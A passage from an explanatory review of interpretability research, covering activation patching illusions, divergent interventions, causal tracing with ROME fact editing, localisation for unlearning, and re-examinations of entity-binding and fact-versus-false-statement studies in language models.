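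They show this with the toy network, treating h1, h2 and h3 as one activation. The direction (0, 0, 1) is h3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. h1 and h3 both equal the input, and patching h3 from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains, and the test appears to reject a good direction.

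The calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its original length, about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it gives an output of 5, so the whole effect survives. Rescaling still doesn't make the test reliable, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same connected part apart from its length, so it passes too. The test detects the illusion only if one treats h1 and h2 as a separate component, as in the earlier example, where removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 1), which has no effect.

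Whether a direction counts as illusory therefore depends on how one divides the model into components. Makelov and colleagues accept that their toy illusion looks like a faithful direction if the hidden layer's coordinates are rotated. In their argument about GPT-2, they assume that attention heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units, and they defend this assumption by citing other studies that found different functions for these components.

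In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. This objection matters little on IOI, where the original logit difference averages about 3.5. Counting changed answers is also a very demanding test. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer 8 head separately, every head changed about 0% of answers, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can share a signal, so that one of them shifts the logits without changing the answer.

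The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and had to work only on that pair, so it may have overfitted. The experiment also tested little more than whether patching the direction makes the model give the answer from the other prompt, which reveals almost nothing about how the model recalls facts. A direction trained on many facts and tested on others would be better evidence.

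The two teams agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues reproduced the IOI results, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activation, and they expect directions with large disconnected parts to be common. The teams disagree about whether such a direction reflects real structure in the model or an artefact of the patch, and about how often DAS would mislead someone who used many training examples and a proper test set. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but think it unlikely that so many MLP blocks contain strong signals that cancel. The whole-component patch seems decisive enough for a claim about how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. If replacing the entire MLP activation doesn't move the answer towards the other name, the block doesn't normally carry the position signal there.

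### When a part has more effect than the whole

The residual stream direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). This is common with DAS, and one might take it to mean that the direction isolates the relevant information better. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that it need not. Let Δ be the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For a direction d of length one, the effect is approximately

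effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Across a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the approximate effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign. In the earlier example, patching the sum direction changed the logit difference by +4, patching the difference direction changed it by −4, and patching the whole component changed it by 0.

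The same can happen when the component does carry the signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a case with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the only direction in which the prompts differ. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the activation in a way that changing the prompt does not.

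DAS will select the halfway direction if it is trained to make the effect as large as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the prompt. On movie reviews that Qwen2.5-0.5B should complete with "great" or "terrible", standard DAS produced 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared. Makelov and colleagues also trained for the largest possible change in logit difference, so this objective may explain part of their 140.7%. The fact that their direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream is not further evidence for it, though their other evidence is unaffected.

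### Activations the model never produces

In the dormant-pathway example, the patch creates the activation (0, 2), which neither prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the model's natural range. Combining parts of two natural activations can easily create one. If the natural activations for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested DAS and two other common intervention methods on language models, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

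Divergence is harmless for many purposes if later computation doesn't use it. For example, if the network uses only the sign of some number, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't change the output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the rest of the activation. But the same change could matter to a claim about what the next layer computes internally.

Grant and colleagues give a small network in which it does mislead. The network answers A if any of three hidden units is active, and one of those units computes

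max(0, a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the three downstream units is zero on all four. Adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets this unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network now answers A, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. The same patch also changes the answer to A for the second B activation, but through a unit that class A inputs do activate. The patch's 100% success rate therefore combines two different mechanisms.

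A divergent activation can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation still produces A when a context variable is low, but it produces a third answer, C, once the variable passes 0.75. Without the patch, the network would not produce C at that value. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence and trying patches in varied contexts.

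Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS for moving away from the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty lowered divergence without reducing accuracy. In simulated data, directions with less divergence transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. But they say that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

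Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether a successful intervention relied on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could affect the answer after an intervention. Liu and Chen then switched them off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. A useful distance measure should usually score those interventions higher than successful ones that did not depend on the pathways. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures did so in only 21–46% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Neither measure exceeded 62% on either task.

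Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They limited each later MLP neuron to its usual range for the answer the model gave, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This measure ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

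DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes. Liu and Chen had made the pathways strong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on subject-verb agreement at the final token, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main directions in which activations vary. The check would miss pathways that rely on unusual combinations of neuron values that are each within their usual range.

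A patch can mislead even when it uses no dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, but they still found a patch in Pythia-1B that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Pythia-1B's activations differ by gender along one direction, and changing them along another can change the verb's number. The patch links the two directions. Activations can vary along both in ordinary text, so the patched activation may be one that the model produces for other sentences.

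Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map than standard DAS. Standard DAS reads the difference between two activations along a direction and writes it back along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, as long as the two are not exactly at right angles, and it can amplify the difference. Standard DAS also had some effect on the invented rule, but a weaker one.

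The method that found the implausible gender rule also found a plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, namely whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Patching this feature changed the tens digit as expected. Sutter and colleagues then moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Prompts with and without a carry were clearly separated, but all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Changing the answer by 10 in either direction required moving an activation parallel to the line dividing the two groups, not across it. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

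Removing the two dimensions found for the carry lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have compensated for the loss. But the small drop, together with the position of the natural prompts, makes it unlikely that the model normally uses this feature to carry the one.

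## Causal tracing of facts and the test of editing them

If patching correctly shows where a model stores a fact, it should help people change that fact. Editing is a useful test because it changes the model's weights rather than its activations, so the patching result doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. In the best-known case, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and then edited facts at the location it found.

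### Tracing a thousand facts

Causal tracing is a denoising form of activation patching that uses Gaussian noise as the corruption. For example, adding noise to the subject's embeddings in "The Space Needle is in downtown" makes "Seattle" much less probable. Restoring one clean activation at a time, for every token and layer, gives a map of which activations bring back the right answer.

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy run, a drop of about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the prompt's last token in the late layers, where the answer has to appear anyway, and at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which was a new finding. Restoring it at the subject's last token at layer 15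 of 48 recovered 8.7 points.

They then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Any single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak centred on layer 17, while attention recovered only 1.6. (The peak is much lower if another subject replaces the noise, as Zhang and Nanda later found.)

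Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the MLP blocks matter. The team restored the residual stream at one layer but held that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. Clean information about the subject therefore seems to need processing by the middle MLP blocks before it can restore the answer.

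The sample is large enough for the confidence intervals to clearly separate the peak from other layers, and the team found similar patterns in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and smaller GPT-2 models. The averages hide some exceptions. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi" and not "Electric", and for some facts no token in the subject had a strong effect. The limits on what one can infer from even precise averages are a more serious problem.

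### From recalling a fact to storing it

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle MLP block reads a representation of the subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers.

This hypothesis concerns the weights, whereas causal tracing replaces activations. To test it, the team developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. The matrix W converts the block's hidden activation k into its output Wk. ROME first computes k*, the average hidden activation at the subject's last token when various random texts precede the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find v*, an output that makes the model give the new answer without greatly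 changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

The matrix C summarises the hidden activations that occur in ordinary text, and using it helps ROME avoid disturbing the block's other outputs. In a two-dimensional example where C has no effect, suppose k* is (1, 0), its current output is (2, 1) and v* is (5, 1). After the edit, (1, 0) produces (5, 1). The output for (0, 1) stays the same, while the output for (0.8, 0.6), which partly resembles k*, changes by 80% as much as the output for k*.

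The team tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of false statements for a model to adopt. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Editing method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it on paraphrases | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
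| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tested that generalised to paraphrases without badly affecting similar subjects. They also tried ROME at every layer and several token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the causal tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

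A weaker hypothesis could also explain the agreement. An edit at the subject's last token probably has to come after the model has combined the words of the name and before attention copies information to the end of the prompt. The middle layers would then be a good place to insert a fact even if the model stored the original elsewhere. The best layer also depended on the editing method. For the two kinds of fine-tuning, the team's searches found that layers 1 and 0 worked best in GPT-2 XL, and layers 21 and 0 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

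### Whether tracing predicts successful edits

Meng and colleagues compared averages, which can match even if tracing gives no information about where individual facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between tracing effects and editing success for each fact. If causal tracing shows where GPT-J stores a particular fact, edits to that fact should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect.

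They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and edited each at nine layers between the first and the last. For the tracing effect, they restored five MLP layers at a time and calculated the share of the lost probability that came back. They measured editing success like this:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit in GPT-J. Yet ROME edited these facts successfully too. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite score each factor could explain:

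| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The layer ROME edited explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and the tracing effect adds almost nothing to that. However, the 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. Suppose that eight layers average 0.98 and the last averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06 within each layer. Knowing the layer would explain about 94% of the variance, even though the first eight layers are equally good.

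This ceiling can't fully explain the result, because tracing also failed to predict the success of less reliable editing methods. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, another dataset, other measures of editing success, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Hase and colleagues then tried to recover the link by making the editing problem more like causal tracing. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the answer "Spain".

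| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Clean | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more probable |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

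They tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in rewrite score. Although much of the variance remained, adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points for any combination of problem and method.

Fact forcing with fine-tuning showed the strongest link, with tracing adding about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 in the other problems. This was statistically significant, but 652 facts at nine layers give nearly 5,900 data points, enough to detect very small effects. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since there is no need for a model to answer correctly when its input is noise. Even for this problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

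### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

ROME's procedure makes this plausible. It calculates an output that will produce the new answer, whether or not the block contributed to the old one. Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", and layer 25 adds nothing. Tracing would correctly identify layer 10. But changing layer 25's contribution from 0 to −8 takes the logit difference from +4 to −4, exactly as changing layer 10's contribution from +4 to −4 would. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, not that it stored the original fact. (Patching a direction the model doesn't normally use can mislead for a similar reason, and Makelov and colleagues had noted the parallel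 with fact editing.)

The same reasoning applies to erasure as Hase and colleagues defined it. An edit only has to make "Spain" less probable, and an edited layer can do that by counteracting the stored fact instead of removing it.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while an editor wants to know where changing the weights will best alter the answer. On this view, their results weaken the argument that successful edits confirm where the model stores facts, but don't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

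### What later papers took from these results

Meng and colleagues themselves inferred from causal tracing that middle MLP blocks store facts. But they presented this as a hypothesis about factual associations, and said that they had not studied other kinds of knowledge, such as logical or spatial knowledge. They never claimed that the layer where tracing peaks for a fact is the best layer to edit. They conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, which suggests that the choice among middle layers shouldn't matter. Hase and colleagues' results contradict the idea that tracing finds the best layer for each fact more directly than they contradict this conjecture. However, the conjecture doesn't explain why ROME could also rewrite facts well outside the middle layers.

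Some later papers treated tracing as a general way to choose a layer. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applied the approach to relations instead of subjects, and edited the fifth MLP layer because of the tracing results. It also cited successful edits at traced locations to support the view that MLP blocks store facts, an inference that Hase and colleagues had questioned. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced a two-layer toy model and edited the first layer because it scored higher. *SIMU* (2025) lists ROME among methods that restrict unlearning to the important parts of a model, although Meng and colleagues had introduced ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge.

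Readers have also overstated the negative result. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that Hase and colleagues had argued that localisation is not useful for editing. But Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts, two models and a few localisation methods, and they warned against applying their conclusions more widely. They also thought that interpretability would probably help with editing at least sometimes.

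### Editing where the model looks up the fact

Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a fuller account of how the model recalls facts is a better guide. They distinguish a lookup stage, where MLP blocks add information such as an athlete's sport to the representation of the athlete's name, from an extraction stage, where later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output may be biased towards the extraction stage. Editing the extraction stage could stop the model from answering in one format while leaving the knowledge available in other formats.

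They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about athletes, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and took the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly as the lookup stage. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then to find the MLP blocks with the largest effect through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts, with the same number of trainable parameters whether they selected the parts by lookup stage, by causal tracing or at random.

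Unlike the rewrite score, their main tests can help to distinguish removing a fact from suppressing an answer. In one, they used ordinary prompts to replace some athletes' sports with false ones, then asked about the sports in multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well, and accuracy on the new answer was more than 40% higher than with any other localisation. In another, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

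Probes also detected the original sport in early layers with nearly 100% accuracy after edits guided by output effects, but were much less accurate after lookup edits. This comparison is weaker evidence because the team had chosen the lookup layers with similar probes, so one would expect edits there to affect what the probes detect.

The advantage did not appear in every task. When the team changed the sport of every basketball player, most localisations performed about equally well, with lookup only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was informative only for edits to randomly chosen athletes, because relearning was too easy or too hard in the other tasks. Still, these results show that localisation can help with editing when it identifies the right stage of the mechanism. Patching can help find that stage, since the team found the lookup layers for CounterFact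 by patching paths between components. Choosing layers only by their effect on the final answer did not work.

### Newer evidence from unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many methods look for the relevant parameters and change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in controlled experiments and concluded that finding and modifying particular parameters does not reliably remove the knowledge.

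*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives a more favourable result for one kind of localisation and identifies parameter vectors that encode specific concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, but directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

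These studies still had to infer where the knowledge was. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location before training. They taught 1- and 7-billion-parameter models personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on text about each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten, so the details to be removed were in a known 15% of those weights.

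Each unlearning method's score was the probability that it changed a randomly chosen weight inside the target set more than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a method that trains directly against the unwanted answers, scored only 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. The two methods that use localisation did no better. A method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, as expected. It also preserved other knowledge well and leaked the fewest email addresses after further fine-tuning.

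This is good evidence that knowing the location can make unlearning more robust, though SimNPO resisted the same attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The method given the true locations also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing where to edit.

The experiment provides less evidence about causal tracing. One of the tested methods, AlphaEdit, derives from ROME, but Boglioni and colleagues chose its early-to-middle layers based on earlier work and did not run causal tracing on their models. They had also scattered the details among individual weights throughout most of the network, so a method that selects whole layers would have trouble isolating them. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such separate places.

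Attempts to remove whole capabilities have also given mixed results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove particular capabilities. This test is less independent than ROME's because the study also found the heads by damaging the model. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's heads and MLP blocks often harms a task as much as ablating its own. They see this as a problem for model editing that assumes separate circuits.

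Even a correct localisation can go out of date as training changes the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how much a circuit had changed by adding up the changes in its edges' patching effects. Circuits changed substantially even for tasks the models already did well, and attention components changed much more than MLP blocks. Some of the change in attention may be noise, since attention circuits also varied more between samples of prompts at the same stage of training.

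Chen and colleagues argue that localisation has seemed successful partly because researchers have tested it mostly on editing and unlearning facts, which depend heavily on the more stable MLP blocks. If so, localisation is likely to be a worse guide to fine-tuning skills that depend on attention, because the important heads may change during training.

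## Published accounts re-examined on wider data

Further training can make an account of a model out of date. An account can also be too narrow from the start if researchers tested it only on short prompts, a single topic or one model. Later teams have tested several published accounts more widely and confirmed much of what the original papers reported, usually as part of a larger explanation.

### How a model finds who loves pie

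A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" has to connect "pie" with "Ann", which is another case of entity binding. In the usual account, the model encodes that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieves the name from that clause.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) point out that the best evidence for this account came from very short lists. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) and Prakash and colleagues (2025) used only two or three clauses and asked only about the last item in each. Two other studies found signs of positional retrieval with seven clauses, but position alone predicted the model's behaviour poorly. A list of two or three clauses has at most one in the middle, so the shortest experiments could hardly have revealed a problem there.

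Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts with up to 20 clauses and patched the residual stream at the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. This activation might carry more than position, so they designed prompt pairs for which three hypotheses predict different answers. In a short example, the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

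| What the patched activation carries | Answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the right clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

They call the three signals positional, lexical and reflexive.

With 20 clauses, the positional signal almost alone determined Gemma-2 2B's answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, which suggests that the signal was imprecise there. In tests of two models with 3 to 20 clauses, the positional signal for middle clauses became less effective as the list grew. The early account was therefore a reasonable description of the prompts it came from.

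In the middle, the model relied on the other two signals instead, and word order within the clause determined which one mattered more. If the answer comes last in its clause, as in "What does Tim love?", the model mostly uses the lexical signal. It can look for the clause containing "Tim" because the activations at "tea" can include information about the earlier name. That doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because a transformer reads from left to right and has not yet seen "tea" when it processes "Tim". According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and retrieves that pointer when it processes the question.

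The table doesn't show whether an activation that makes the model answer "pie" contains the finished answer or a pointer to it. To test this, the team changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the base prompt. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the source prompt's answer, but patching one layer later did. The failure at the earlier layer was expected, because the team had picked that layer on the grounds that finished answers did not transfer there. The informative result is that patching there does produce "pie" when the base prompt contains that word.

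### How much each signal explains

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a formula for how the signals combine. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to clauses P, L and R, then

score of clause i = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex (if i = L) + w_ref (if i = R)

Here N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. The lexical and reflexive weights can also vary with position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The team fitted the formula to interventions on Gemma-2 2B and tested it on held-out combinations of P, L and R. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions, where 1 means identical.

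| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Approximate position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper represents the earlier view with the exact-position version, which does worse than treating every clause as equally likely. That comparison is a little harsh, because the exact version puts all its probability on one clause and so gets no credit when the model picks an adjacent one. Much of the positional account's error came from treating position as exact, since letting it be approximate accounts for between half and three quarters of the improvement from the third row to the first. The two new signals account for the rest.

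The paper's abstract describes the result as 95% agreement, but 0.95 is a similarity between distributions (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not the share of answers the formula gets right. Each actual distribution is an average over 150 interventions, so a broad curve around clause 6 could mean that the model spreads its probability over several clauses every time, or that it puts most of its probability on a single neighbouring clause that differs from prompt to prompt.

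The general pattern has much wider support than the account it extends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found it in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks they tried on two of those models. It also held when they phrased each clause in one of 12 ways chosen at random. Smaller amounts of filler between the clauses changed little, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest that this might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

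A mixture that changes along the list might also help explain Rai and colleagues' earlier finding that a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list worked badly for the eighth.

### Facts against false statements

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts that contradict memorised facts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this prompt by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". GPT-2 favoured the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

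In this study, the team converted each component's output at the last position directly into logits to see which answer it favoured, and then changed how strongly particular heads attended to the false answer. They did not use activation patching. In GPT-2, heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of the total push towards the true answer. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by raising the logit of "Apple". Multiplying this attention by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

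Ortu and colleagues presented this as evidence that a few attention values can control which mechanism wins. They said that their models were small and their prompts simple, and they left open for future work whether the result depended on prompt structure or extended to larger models and more varied data.

### The same facts as questions

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first checked the original paper's claim that the models complete every base sentence correctly when no false statement precedes it. GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. After rebuilding the datasets, the team still reproduced the main findings in both models, including the importance of a few heads and how they suppress the false answer. They found less support for the claim that early layers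 store the fact at the subject's position, especially in Pythia.

Dotsinski and colleagues then replaced "Redefine" with another word in some prompts. In others, they added a question after the false statement, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that the model could not simply finish the same sentence again. The table shows the share of true answers in GPT-2 before and after they multiplied the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer by five, counting only prompts where the model gave one of the two expected answers. They call this change an ablation, although it strengthens the heads. The last column is calculated from their counts.

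| Prompt | True answers before | True answers after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% | 16 |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 |
| "Verify" | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 16 |

Asking a question raised GPT-2's accuracy about as much as strengthening the two heads did. Repeating the sentence word for word was therefore a large part of why the false answer dominated in the original experiment.

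Dotsinski and colleagues also conclude that the intervention's effectiveness depends largely on the opening word, but a rough comparison of odds suggests that it held up better across wordings than they concluded. In percentages, "Review" ends up almost 20 points below "Validate". However, the odds of a true answer against a false one rise by a factor of 13 to 23 in every row, and "Review" has the largest increase. The wording mainly changes the odds before the intervention, and the two heads then have a fairly similar effect. The comparison is rough because the odds for a whole set of prompts can hide differences between them.

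The 94% in the last row also needs care. Strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. The model answered most of the remaining prompts with some other word, so it gave the true answer to about 64% of all 4,329 questions. We would expect this if the heads suppress copying and do not retrieve facts.

### Products named after their makers

The choice of topic mattered more. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and the answer to nearly all of these was the company that makes a product. The product's name often begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model can take the answer from the subject without recalling the fact. This probably explains why the subject's position looked so important.

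Strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. In every other category, GPT-2 still repeated the false statement more often than not. The original 50% was therefore an average over topics where the intervention worked well and topics where it didn't, and the choice of data gave more weight to the topics where it worked well.

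Dotsinski and colleagues infer that GPT-2 uses different heads for different topics. The heads that contributed most differed slightly for less common topics. But topics also differ in how well GPT-2 recalls the facts and in whether the subject gives away the answer, and the team says it could not separate these causes. A test on another dataset gave a similar result, but only 228 of its prompts passed the team's filters.

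In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the truth, only raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%. Either Llama uses more heads for this task, or converting activations directly into logits fails to find the specialised ones. The team accepts that its experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. About half of Llama's final logits for the two answers appeared only in the last layer. The team could not explain this late appearance, and it gives some reason to doubt the method.

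### A broader job for two heads

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are also the negative name movers in the published IOI circuit. Ortu and colleagues noted that earlier work had found that these heads suppress copying in GPT-2. It is therefore unclear whether the heads suppress false answers specifically or whatever the model is about to copy.

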